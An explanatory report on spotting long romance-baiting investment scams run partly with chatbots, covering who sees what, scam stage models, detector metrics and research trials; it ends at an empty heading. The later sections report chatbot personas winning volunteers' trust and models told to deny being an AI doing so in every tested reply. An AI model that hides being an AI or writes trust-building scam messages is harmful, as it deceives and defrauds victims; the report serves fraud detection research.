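# Detecting slow manipulation campaigns run with chatbots when each message looks harmless

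## What a slow-burn campaign is and who can see which part of it

A slow-burn campaign is an organised attempt to exploit people by building their trust over days, weeks or months before making the harmful request. The best-known form is romance-baiting, in which a fraudster starts a romance or friendship with a stranger online and then steers that person into a fake investment. Police and newspapers often call it pig butchering, comparing the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter. Chatbots now write or translate part of the conversation, so the companies that supply the AI models might be able to step in, as might those that carry the messages. Their ability to recognise a campaign in which each message looks harmless on its own depends largely on what each company can see.

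In this invented case, Martin is a 61-year-old widower in Ohio. One Monday he gets a text asking if the vet appointment is still on for Thursday. He replies that it's the wrong number. The sender, who gives her name as Lin, apologises and asks whether he has a dog too. On day 5 Lin suggests switching to a messaging app, saying her texts keep failing when she travels. For the next three weeks they talk about breakfast, his late wife, her divorce and his bad knee, and she sends photos. Neither of them mentions money. In week five Lin says that her uncle, who used to work at a bank, taught her to trade cryptocurrency, then drops the subject. In week six Martin asks about it. Lin talks him through opening an account at a real exchange, buying $500 of cryptocurrency and forwarding it to a fake trading site. The site shows a profit within days, and he manages to withdraw $100. In week seven he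 sends $60,000 of his retirement savings. When he tries to withdraw some of it in week eight, the site requires him to pay $9,000 in tax first. He pays, and Lin stops answering.

Lin runs twenty such chats at once from a guarded compound in Cambodia. He uses a translation app that a small software firm built on a large company's AI model. He pastes in what Martin writes, types his reply in Chinese, and asks for it in warm, casual American English.

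Most of these details match real cases. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day exchange in which the scammer asked to change messengers on day 5, in the twelfth message, and pushed a fake trading app on day 12. The relative in finance and the withdrawal fee come from OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), an account of a network that the company banned from ChatGPT. Victims have told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about fake sites that let them withdraw a small sum early on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes these frauds largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

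### Three conditions

A slow-burn campaign has a hidden aim, a sustained relationship and a delayed harmful request. That request may come from the victim. Spokoyny and colleagues describe one common approach in which the manipulator never asks for money but leads the victim to ask whether he may invest, as Martin did. A detector that relies on spotting a demand may therefore miss the campaign until the money is gone.

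A one-message scam has neither the relationship nor the delay of a slow-burn campaign. Fake road-toll notices, for example, put the threat and the demand for payment in a single text, which gives a filter something to detect. These notices helped push up reports of government impersonation by 40% in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Spokoyny and colleagues place tech-support fraud in a middle class of scams that need a live conversation but rarely last more than a few days.

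Open persuasion has no hidden aim. A charity fundraiser or a car dealer may spend months skillfully building a relationship with someone, but that person knows the goal is a donation or a sale.

Ordinary courtship is hard to tell apart from a slow-burn campaign. In both, two strangers meet online, move to a private messenger, swap photos, and at some point talk about money. The campaign differs only in its hidden aim, which may leave no trace in the text for the first month. For example, Lin's messages from weeks two to four could all have come from an honest courtship.

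Sexual grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust before the abuse begins, meets the same three conditions. So does the recruitment of spies, where an intelligence officer may befriend an official long before asking for a document.

### Five observers

The model provider, the company that runs the AI model, can see whatever fraudsters submit in their prompts, which can be a great deal. OpenAI used pasted chats to reconstruct the fraud network's whole routine, from the first public comment to the last invented fee. But it could not see whether anyone paid, and could only partly see where the messages ended up.

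A deployer is a business or developer that builds its own product on a provider's model, like the firm behind Lin's translation app. The provider sees less when a deployer is involved, because requests from all the app's users can reach it under one developer account. In that case, only the deployer can tell which requests come from the same person, and a small software firm may have nobody assigned to look for manipulation.

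The platform is the dating, social or messaging service on which the fraudster contacts the victim. Nearly 60% of the people who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 told the FTC that it began on social media. Fraudsters then move the conversation elsewhere. OpenAI's network typically proposed another messaging app within days, so the first platform's operator could see only the small talk. If the second service uses end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices can decode the messages, so its operator cannot read them either. The operator still has account data, such as an account's age and how many strangers it writes to.

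The victim's phone holds both sides of the exchange in readable form, across every service. This makes on-device detection attractive, because a detector running on the user's own phone can read the conversation without sending messages to a company. But access to the whole conversation does not guarantee that the manipulation will be recognised. Victims have the same access, and of the 3,780 people the FBI notified in 2025 that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% had not known.

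The victim's bank usually gets involved late. Victims report sending scammers more money through bank payments than by any other method, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), so banks are well placed to stop payments. Recovering money afterwards is harder. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 incidents of all kinds and secured 58% of the money at stake. Only 64 of those incidents involved investment fraud against people aged 60 and over, although that age group filed 16,926 investment fraud complaints that year. A likely reason is that someone in Martin's position discovers the fraud weeks after the first large transfer, when there is nothing left to freeze.

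| Observer | In view in Martin's case | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each translation request, mixed with those of the app's other users | Which user sent it, whether Martin received the result, any payment |
| Deployer (the translation app's maker) | The worker's account and its requests for all twenty chats | Messages written without the app, the trading site, any payment |
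| Platform (the messaging app) | Lin's account, its age, its contacts and any user reports; the text only without end-to-end encryption | The wrong-number text, the use of a chatbot, any payment |
| Martin's phone | The full conversation from the first text, and the visits to the trading site | Lin's other nineteen targets, the worker, the use of a chatbot |
| Martin's bank | Transfers to a genuine exchange from week six | Lin, the conversation, where the money goes after the exchange |

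The deployer and the platform could notice that one account is courting twenty people, while a man's phone and bank could detect that he is moving his savings. Combining this evidence would require companies to share data about customers, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

### Three ways of using a chatbot

What the provider and the deployer can see also depends on how the fraudsters use the model. In Martin's case, a human worker pastes messages in for translation or drafting. The network OpenAI described did the same, but used ChatGPT directly, so there was no deployer. Its operators mostly translated short comments between Chinese and Japanese or English. They sometimes asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman and supplied her biography, which typically included dabbling in online investment. The provider therefore sees only fragments of the conversation, and many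 people with a partner abroad submit similar ones.

An automated persona doesn't need a human to type each reply. A program passes each incoming message to the model through a developer interface and sends back the answer. Spokoyny and colleagues built such a system, Chatterbox, which plays the victim to study scammers. It can draw on 37 personas with fixed life stories, synthetic selfies and a memory that carries over from one messaging service to the next. Humans supervised it. In the 28-day exchange, it was convincing enough that the scammer, on getting no confirmation that the trading app was installed, professed to be "very worried about you". A model that can play the victim, Martin, for a month can presumably also play the scammer, Lin. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters already use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

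Automation has one drawback for the fraudster. A model generally keeps no memory between requests, so the program has to resend the persona's description and much of the earlier conversation each time. The provider therefore receives all of this together in a single request, whereas a worker who pastes in messages by hand sends it only in fragments.

A dating app can also run personas itself, so that customers chat with software they mistake for other members. The app's owner is then both platform and deployer, and it profits from the deception it is best placed to notice. The harm may also look different, with customers making many small payments for messages over a long period. To a bank, these payments resemble any other subscription.

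Complaint data cannot show how common each of these uses is, partly because victims may not know that AI was involved, just as Martin could hardly have known about the translation app. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, and confidence and romance fraud for only $19 million. The FBI reads the gap between AI-related investment losses and the far larger total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved.

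### How to score a detector

Monitoring can work on three scales. Message-level monitoring judges each message or reply by itself. Conversation-level monitoring judges the course of one exchange, using its earlier messages. Account-level monitoring judges everything that one account, or a group of linked accounts, does across conversations. Whatever the scale, the same few numbers describe how well a detector does. Suppose, with made-up counts, that a platform examines 10,000 accounts:

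| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- The base rate is how common real campaigns are among all the cases examined: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of real campaigns that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
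- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real campaigns: 80 of 278, or about 29%.

Seven in ten of the flagged accounts here belong to innocent people because innocent accounts are so numerous, even though recall and the false positive rate both look respectable. A lower base rate would raise that share.

Evaluating a detector for slow-burn campaigns also requires measuring detection delay, the number of messages or days that pass before it flags a campaign. A flag on Lin in week eight would count towards recall but come too late to protect Martin's savings.

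### Reported losses and why they are too low

The FBI received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with losses totaling $8.65 billion, almost a third more than the year before. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the category closest to romance-baiting, accounted for $7.2 billion of that. Losses from confidence and romance fraud were $929 million, across 23,159 complaints.

The FTC's figures for the same year are $7.9 billion for investment scams and $1.48 billion for romance scams. The FTC notice gives the romance figure as "million", evidently a misprint, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* uses the agency's own data to report $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone. Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database also includes complaints made to the FBI.

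A few very large losses account for most of the money lost to romance scams. Global Dating Insights' figures for the third quarter of 2025 give a median loss of $2,218 per victim and imply an average of roughly $35,000. Most victims of long campaigns are probably among those who lost larger amounts.

None of these categories matches the slow-burn campaign. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so Martin's would count as either investment fraud or romance fraud. The investment category also includes Ponzi schemes, and the romance category includes callers who pose as a grandchild in trouble. The agencies also do not share a definition of a scam, as Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit office in *Consumer Protection*, and the government has no single estimate of the total.

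The larger problem is that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, according to a survey-based study that the FTC cites. People who do not yet know that they are victims cannot complain at all. Martin was in this position in week seven, when he was watching his balance rise. The FTC also took no reports during the government shutdown of 2025.

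Corrections for underreporting vary enormously. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total for all internet crime, $20.9 billion, by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. The FTC's newest report, from October 2026, covers people aged 60 and over, who reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the agency's estimate of the true cost as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. The range is that wide because underreporting, especially of large losses, "is not well understood", according to the agency, as quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). These corrections cover fraud or internet crime in general, and the right correction for romance-baiting, with its large losses and embarrassed victims, could easily be higher or lower.

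## Stage models of romance and investment fraud

A stage model describes a fraud as an ordered series of phases, each with its own aim and typical behaviour. Martin's case followed such a series, from the misdirected text to the invented tax. If most campaigns run in a similar order, an observer who knows the order might recognise a campaign partway through, before the victim sends much money.

### Crime scripts

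The idea of dividing a crime into stages comes from criminology. In his 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Derek Cornish borrowed the notion of a script from cognitive science, where it means the sequence of events that people expect in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, customers sit down, order, eat and pay. Cornish used scripts to break crimes into steps, which makes it easier to see where someone could intervene. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces his script for car theft, in which the thief picks a car without an alarm, breaks the ignition lock, drives out of the car park and later abandons the car. An immobiliser can keep him from starting the engine, an attendant can stop him at the exit, and a tracking device can lead police to the car.

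*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) builds a script for online romance scams from 50 empirical studies. The script has nine scenes, from preparation to aftermath, and most of them list several ways to reach the same goal. In the payment scene, for instance, the victim may make a bank transfer, buy gift cards or send cryptocurrency. Criminologists call one path through these options a track, and Martin's fraud would be one. Because each fraud follows only one track, and some scammers skip whole steps, a detector that required every action in the script would miss nearly every fraud.

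### Whitty's model of the dating scam

In the older kind of romance scam, a supposed partner asks for money to deal with an emergency. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people who had fallen for one, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen of them had lost money, and losses ranged from £300 to £240,000. Whitty's model has seven stages:

1. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner.
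2. The victim comes across a profile that fits the ideal.
3. The criminal grooms the victim, with messages morning and evening and an exchange of secrets, and may end by asking for a small gift as a test.
4. In the sting, the criminal asks for money, either starting with a small sum or inventing a crisis that calls for a large one.
5. The requests continue. If the victim has refused, the criminal may ask for something extreme and then settle for less.
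6. In a few cases, the criminal persuades a victim who has run out of money to undress on a webcam, and may later use the recording for blackmail.
7. The criminal returns, perhaps as a police officer who can recover the money for a fee, or confesses to the fraud and claims to have truly fallen in love.

The first stage is a state of mind that nobody can read from the messages, so detection can only start with the profile or the grooming. The length of the grooming varied widely. One woman sent over £90,000 in a weekend after about a month of grooming. Another victim broke off contact with one scammer after two weeks, when she heard about a business trip to Nigeria, but kept trusting a second scammer who had waited more than a year before asking for anything.

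Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the same fraud into five stages, based on posts from a support group and interviews with victims and an officer of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. Among the ten earlier models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared, some had only a few steps and one had 16, so the number of stages is partly the author's choice.

### Sha zhu pan and the interviews with 26 victims

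The victims Whitty studied mostly paid to help someone they loved. In romance-baiting, the victim also expects a profit. According to Spokoyny and colleagues, the scheme emerged in China in early 2016 under the name *sha zhu pan*, or "pig butchering". *Persuasive Schemes for Financial Exploitation in Online Romance Scam* (Wang and Zhou, 2022) analyses the persuasion techniques of scammers who target Chinese speakers and identifies three stages. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unified stage model that links each phase to theories from psychology and communication research. It lists the victim's wish for self-improvement among the motives scammers exploit, and an offer to teach someone to trade fits that wish well.

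*Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the victims' side. It draws on interviews with 26 victims, 21 of them men, with an average age of 48, and divides the fraud into seven phases. In the lure, the scammer makes contact, often with a wrong-number text and in six cases through a dating app. The bond, which lasted 3 to 11 months, consists of daily conversation, personal confidences and agreement on almost everything. Seven victims spoke to the scammer by phone and three by video, where the face matched the photos. In the bait, the scammer mentions investing as a hobby or a sideline, sometimes tailoring the story to the victim. One victim who had talked about student debt was told that the same investments had paid off the scammer's own debts.

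In the feed stage, victims opened accounts on fake trading sites and put in $20 to $125. Every account showed the money growing two- to fivefold, but only three victims reported being able to withdraw any. The scammers told all 26 victims not to discuss the investments with anyone. In the squeeze stage, which lasted one to seven months, victims received several messages or calls a day about urgent deals, often with a minimum stake of tens of thousands of dollars. The cut stage came when victims refused to invest more and tried to withdraw their money. Sixteen were asked on the site to pay a fee or tax first, and four did. In the encore stage, people posing as police, lawyers or recovery agents contacted victims again. Fifteen victims paid fake officials between $120 and $1,700.

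### Shorter schemes and how they line up

Newer stage models have fewer phases. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, uses three: Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, low-level workers contact strangers in bulk and screen them. One trafficked worker had to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Promising targets are invited to an encrypted app.

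Line is the trust-building stage, the long middle phase after first contact and before any request for money. Sinker is the financial exploitation stage, which senior staff take over once the worker has won the victim's trust. The move from Line to Sinker is therefore an actual handover of the victim from one person to another. The maker of Lin's translation app might see a different worker's account take over the chat with Martin.

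OpenAI's reports on scams use a three-stage model: the ping (cold contact), the zing (an attempt to stir up enthusiasm or fear) and the sting (the extraction of money or personal data). The model fits a fake toll notice as well as a romance scam, so it is no guide to how long any stage should last.

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the kill chain, a cybersecurity term for the ordered steps of an attack on a computer network. The three phases of its Scam Kill Chain are initial contact, engagement and termination. Termination begins with the decisive step, such as a request for payment. The researchers used language models to fit 11,573 scam reports from victims into these phases. The reports came from the Better Business Bureau, a US non-profit that collects consumer complaints.

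The table lines up the six schemes. The match is approximate, and a dash means that the scheme gives the event no clear place.

| Event | Whitty | Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan | Oak and Shafiq | Gressel and colleagues | OpenAI | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of target | Motivated victim | Setup, Hunt | – | – | – | – |
| First contact | Ideal profile | Hook | Lure | Hook | Ping | Initial contact |
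| Move to a private app | – | Shift | Lure | Hook | – | – |
| Trust-building | Grooming | Grooming | Bond | Line | Zing | Engagement |
| First mention of investing | – | – | Bait | Line | Zing | Engagement |
| First payment | Sting | Sting, Payout | Feed | Sinker | Sting | Termination |
| Larger payments | Continuation | Sting, Payout | Squeeze | Sinker | Sting | Termination |
| Blocked withdrawal, disappearance | – | Aftermath | Cut | Sinker | Sting | Termination |
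| Renewed exploitation | Sexual abuse, re-victimisation | Squeeze, Aftermath | Encore | – | – | – |

Oak and Shafiq use "squeeze" for the pressure to invest more, whereas Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan use it for blackmail and threats against a victim who has stopped paying. The longer models also separate events that the shorter ones include in broader stages. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan give the move to a private app its own scene, and Oak and Shafiq give the first mention of investing its own phase. Software can find both events in the text, but deciding when "engagement" begins requires interpretation.

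### What an observer could look for in each phase

At first contact, the signs are a thin pretext, such as a wrong number, and the same opening message sent to many strangers. Martin can see only the pretext, but the platform can detect both if it can read the messages.

Next, the scammer screens the victim for wealth, usually with questions that sound like ordinary politeness, such as those about job, city and daily routine. A question about investment experience in the first few days is more unusual. In a 28-day exchange with Chatterbox, the UC San Diego system that plays the victim, the scammer first asked about age, occupation and routine, and only after day 10 asked about the victim's account at Coinbase, a real cryptocurrency exchange.

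The move to a private app is easy to spot because someone has to name the app or send a number. Chatterbox flags requests to move with a simple pattern search for phone numbers.

During trust-building, an observer could look for fast intimacy, such as declarations of love or plans for a shared future between people who have never met. Mirroring is a subtler sign. When Chatterbox's persona mentioned going to bed by 23:00, the scammer claimed to go to bed at about 23:30. Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to label the trust-building techniques in each conversation. It labeled appeals to liking and affinity in 95.7% of conversations but urgency or scarcity in only 6.7%, so a filter that looks for pressure would find little in this phase. Some scammers warned their targets about cryptocurrency scams, which made the scammers seem less suspicious when they later brought up cryptocurrency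 themselves.

Scammers can ask for secrecy at two points. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan place the request in the grooming scene, where the scammer asks the victim to hide the relationship from family and friends, supposedly to protect it from their judgement. In Oak and Shafiq's study, the request came later, when scammers told victims to keep the investments secret on the pretext of market confidentiality.

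The first mention of investing tends to be casual. In Chatterbox, the scammer sent the victim a link to a Bitcoin magazine and asked whether they had heard of the currency, then mentioned a relative's expertise and offered lessons. A keyword search would flag these messages, but it would also flag honest conversations about Bitcoin.

The small early payout is a less reliable warning sign. Gressel and colleagues report that early wins often include real withdrawals, but only 3 of the 26 victims Oak and Shafiq studied had one. A bank that waited to see $100 come back from an exchange would have missed most of those cases. All 26 victims saw a growing balance on the fake site, but only their own devices could have detected it.

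### When the signs appear

Chatterbox provides the best timing data because it recorded conversations as they happened. Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted its fake profiles on Truth Social and Bluesky, and the system talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46.3 days. Half of the conversations had at least 26 messages. The paper is inconsistent about duration, with more than half of conversations lasting over 3.5 days according to one passage and over 5 days according to another.

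Scammers asked to change apps in 63.4% of conversations, usually early. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp were much longer. Those from Bluesky had a median of 55 messages, compared with 19 for those that stayed on the platform, and those from Truth Social had a median of 73, compared with 21. Conversations that end early have less time to move, so these figures don't show that changing apps keeps a victim talking.

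Payment details came much later. Spokoyny and colleagues put cryptocurrency addresses and payment services at a median of 75 messages or more, although their breakdown by type gives slightly lower numbers:

| Detail in the conversation | Median message at which it appears | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another messaging app | 11 | – |
| Web link | 24 | 9.4% |
| Email address | 60.5 | 4.4% |
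| Account on Cash App, a payment service | 70 | 3.7% |
| Image with payment or platform details | 70 | 4.1% |
| Cryptocurrency address | 74 | 2.9% |

The paper also gives a median of 24 messages for the request to change apps, the same figure it reports elsewhere for sharing a phone number.

These medians cover only the conversations in which the detail appeared. Most conversations ended well before message 75, which arrives after roughly 13 days at the average pace of about six messages a day. In 83% of conversations, there was never a link, an address or any of the other payment or contact details that the researchers counted. A filter triggered only by payment terms would have found nothing in the great majority of these scams.

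That is far quicker than the 3 to 11 months that Oak and Shafiq's victims described. Part of the difference comes from the design of the honeypot. It was instructed to act like a novice eager to learn about making money, which may have hurried the scammers along, and its seven-week deployment was too short to capture a three-month friendship. Oak and Shafiq's sample probably overrepresents long scams, since people who went through a long and costly deception may be likelier to volunteer for an interview. Campaigns may also vary that much in length. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found reports of romance scams that lasted a few days and of one that lasted eight years, so no fixed observation period would suit every campaign.

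### How far to trust the models

Most of these models are based on what victims remembered afterwards. Oak and Shafiq list recall bias as a limitation of their study, and some of Whitty's interviewees were describing events from several years earlier. Hindsight may also make the sequence look neater than it was, because people who know how the story ended tend to see every friendly message as preparation. Court records and news stories have the same problem. Maras and Ives (2024) took their 59 cases from such sources, according to *Supplementary Material A. State-of-the-Art on Sha Zhu Pan Scams*. None of the ten models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared used information directly from offenders. Gressel and colleagues partly fill this gap by interviewing insiders, who describe much the same order of events.

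Completed frauds are also a biased sample of attempted ones. Workers in the compounds drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Victim interviews include few of these abandoned attempts, but a platform would see many. The early phases of a stage model may therefore describe successful scams better than typical attempts.

The order of the phases varies. Whitty found that criminals went back to grooming when a victim refused to pay, and that some skipped the small first request and went straight to a crisis. In the Chatterbox exchange, the Bitcoin talk of days 5 to 10 was mixed with messages about meals, exercise and sleep. Lin likewise mentioned the uncle in week five and then dropped the subject. A detector that expects each phase to end before the next begins would fail to track either exchange. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan allow for such loops in their script,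 but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it against court files or interviews with offenders.

Scam groups also mix schemes, so the same courtship can lead to a fake investment, a hospital bill, blackmail with intimate photos or a request to pass on stolen money. Some scammers' messages to Chatterbox included a Nigerian codeword that fraudsters use to recognise one another, while others were in Chinese, so the fake profiles probably attracted quite different groups. About 60% of the victims Oak and Shafiq studied believed they were in a romantic relationship. The rest thought they had found a mentor or business partner, and looking for declarations of love would miss these cases.

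The Scam Kill Chain also has a weakness when used to study slow campaigns. Sun and colleagues discarded any scammer action they could not link to a psychological technique, and their conversations average fewer than four rounds of engagement, so months of small talk can shrink to a line or two. Even so, they found that the first contact, and sometimes the first round after it, was often too ambiguous to reveal a scam. Language models were only moderately successful at predicting what the scammer would do next.

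The most serious gap for detection is the lack of a comparison group, because none of these studies counted the same signs in honest relationships. The Chatterbox team ended any conversation that did not look like a scam, as research ethics required. Its data can suggest how many campaigns a given sign would catch, but not how many innocent couples it would flag. Scammers ask to change apps in 63.4% of conversations, but that figure is of little use without the same figure for people who have just met on a dating site.

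### Which transitions separate fraud from courtship

Without those counts, the comparison has to rest mainly on what honest people plausibly do. Moving to a private app and talking about money in ordinary ways are both common in honest courtship, so they do almost nothing to distinguish it from a scam. Growing intimacy helps only slightly more. Some honest couples fall in love within days, while the scammers Oak and Shafiq describe took months, so a detector based on speed would flag those couples and miss slow scammers.

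A more useful sign is a meeting that never happens. Whitty notes that people dating honestly online usually try to meet within weeks, whereas the scammers claimed to live abroad and kept finding reasons not to come. But the research behind that contrast dates from 2006 and 2008, and many honest relationships would fail the test, including those of couples separated by a visa, soldiers on deployment, and friends who met through a game. Lin and Martin met through a wrong number, so neither had a particular reason to propose a meeting in the first month.

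The clearest difference from an honest relationship appears when one person moves from talking about money to directing the other person's money, as Lin did in week six. Honest partners sometimes recommend an investment, but few guide someone they have never met through a deposit on an unfamiliar site. A request to keep the investment secret makes fraud considerably more likely, as does a quick profit followed by pressure to put in far more. A demand for tax before a withdrawal comes after the savings are gone, but it is close to conclusive, particularly if the site refuses to deduct the tax from the balance, as happened to one victim in Oak and Shafiq.

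The signs that best separate fraud from courtship are therefore among the last to appear. A detector that waits for the guided deposit has about a week to protect Martin's savings. One that acts on the move to another app on day 5 has more than a month, but it would also flag many people who have just met someone they like.

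## Chatbots in the trust-building stage, and why message filters miss them

For most of the time Martin knows Lin, a detector would have only friendly conversation to analyze. A chatbot also helps a fraudster most at this stage, because the work consists of writing many warm messages, often in a language the worker doesn't speak. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people from inside the scam compounds about this work. They then tested whether a chatbot could win strangers' trust over a week of texting, and whether commercial moderation tools would flag such conversations.

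### What the compounds use chatbots for

The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe, so the sample probably overrepresents those who had got out.

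The study's best-known figure is that 87% of the workforce handles the Hook and Line stages, which consist almost entirely of typed conversation. This figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers reconstructed its structure from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that HR employees confirmed. Other divisions may split the work differently. The figure is also an estimate of how much work chatbots could take over, which is much more than they were doing at the time.

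The evidence on actual use comes from 34 interviews with insiders, held from late 2024 onwards. All of them reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers copied text into and out of the chatbot by hand, mainly to polish their drafts, translate messages, or get a reply based on the chat so far. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could produce different emotional tones.

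Fewer than 35% of these insiders described anything closer to automation, such as machine-written variations on the wrong-number text, or one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its developer interface. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that compounds also collect ransoms for these workers, including $40,000 from one family. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police raids on the compounds to push the groups towards automation.

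Even then, the researchers expect senior staff to keep handling the final step of taking the money, which requires improvising when a victim resists. If the model writes only the friendly messages, its provider may never receive a request for money or a link to a fake trading site. But the network that OpenAI banned used ChatGPT for the whole routine, including the invented fees.

### A week of texting with a chatbot

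In the trial, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were human. One was a member of university staff, and the other was a program built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The program gave the model a life story, a plan for each day and a memory of earlier conversations, and made its texting habits look human. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

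The 22 people who finished the trial gave the chatbot an average trust score of 3.78 on a five-point scale and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally (p = 0.007). The chatbot's lead was clearest on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level on reliability or on a separate scale for trust in online communication. Participants also sent the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

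The chatbot persuaded 46% of the 22 participants to install its app, against 18% for the human. This result is weaker than it looks, because those percentages are only about ten people and four. The paper gives no p-value, and with these counts the difference would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test for paired answers only if everyone who said yes to the human also said yes to the chatbot. The two also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the chatbot recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have written itself, so some people may have installed it as a favour to a friend.

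Other limits apply to the whole trial. The volunteers came from a university community and its contacts, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Because daily chat was compulsory, the trial cannot show whether a chatbot would keep a stranger's interest after a wrong-number text. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and a quota to meet under threat of violence. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than sending $60,000.

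Whether a chatbot can outdo a practised scammer therefore remains open, but it could clearly play the part for a week. Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. When the researchers told participants that one of their two partners was a chatbot, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, but that alone would not lead people to the right partner, and guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained usable clues that participants missed when they had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

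### Asking the chatbot whether it is one

One possible safeguard is to train models to admit being an AI whenever someone asks, but it failed in the trial. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to deny being an AI, and it did, using cover stories to explain its slips. One participant grew suspicious but was reassured when the chatbot said it was typing between work projects.

Gressel and colleagues then gave the same persona and instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They tested each model 20 times on each of five challenges, which ranged from "Are you a bot?" to a reproach that using AI to deceive people is unethical. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 replies.

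The researchers have since repeated the test on newer models, and Greenberg published the results in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when told that the deception was unethical. A suspicious victim would probably start by simply asking whether they were talking to an AI or a bot. When asked only that, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations, and Claude never did.

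Studies with more models and questions found similar results. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in text conversations. Most of them nearly always disclosed that they were AIs when set up as plain assistants, but did so less than half the time when given a persona. When instructed to hide that they were AIs, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. The rate was still below 25% when they were also instructed to always disclose if asked. *RealityTest* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used questions written by members of the public. Across 17 text models, disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% when someone asked directly. A one-sentence instruction to hide the truth cut the rates of even the models that disclosed most often to between 3% and 27%.

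A persona can also make a chatbot less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even if it isn't told to lie. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models asked about their expertise almost always said they were AI, but when playing a professional they did so in only 36.2% of replies.

Gausen and colleagues still favour the safeguard, because a fraudster can omit an "AI assistant" label more easily than remove a behaviour trained into the model. They suggest several ways to strengthen that behaviour, including training against instructions designed to break it. They concede that the safeguard cannot help people who never ask. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of participants asked directly, even though the researchers had told them to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because asking might offend a real match.

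A more basic limit for slow campaigns is that self-disclosure works only against automated personas, and the interviews suggest that most chats still have a human at the keyboard. If Martin asked whether Lin was a bot, the worker could truthfully answer no. Even a truthful yes would not reveal a fraud, since companion apps also run on chatbots. Fraudsters could also switch to a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed. Reliable disclosure would not have prevented Martin's loss, but it would still be useful because it would make full automation harder on the major providers' models.

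### What three moderation tools flagged

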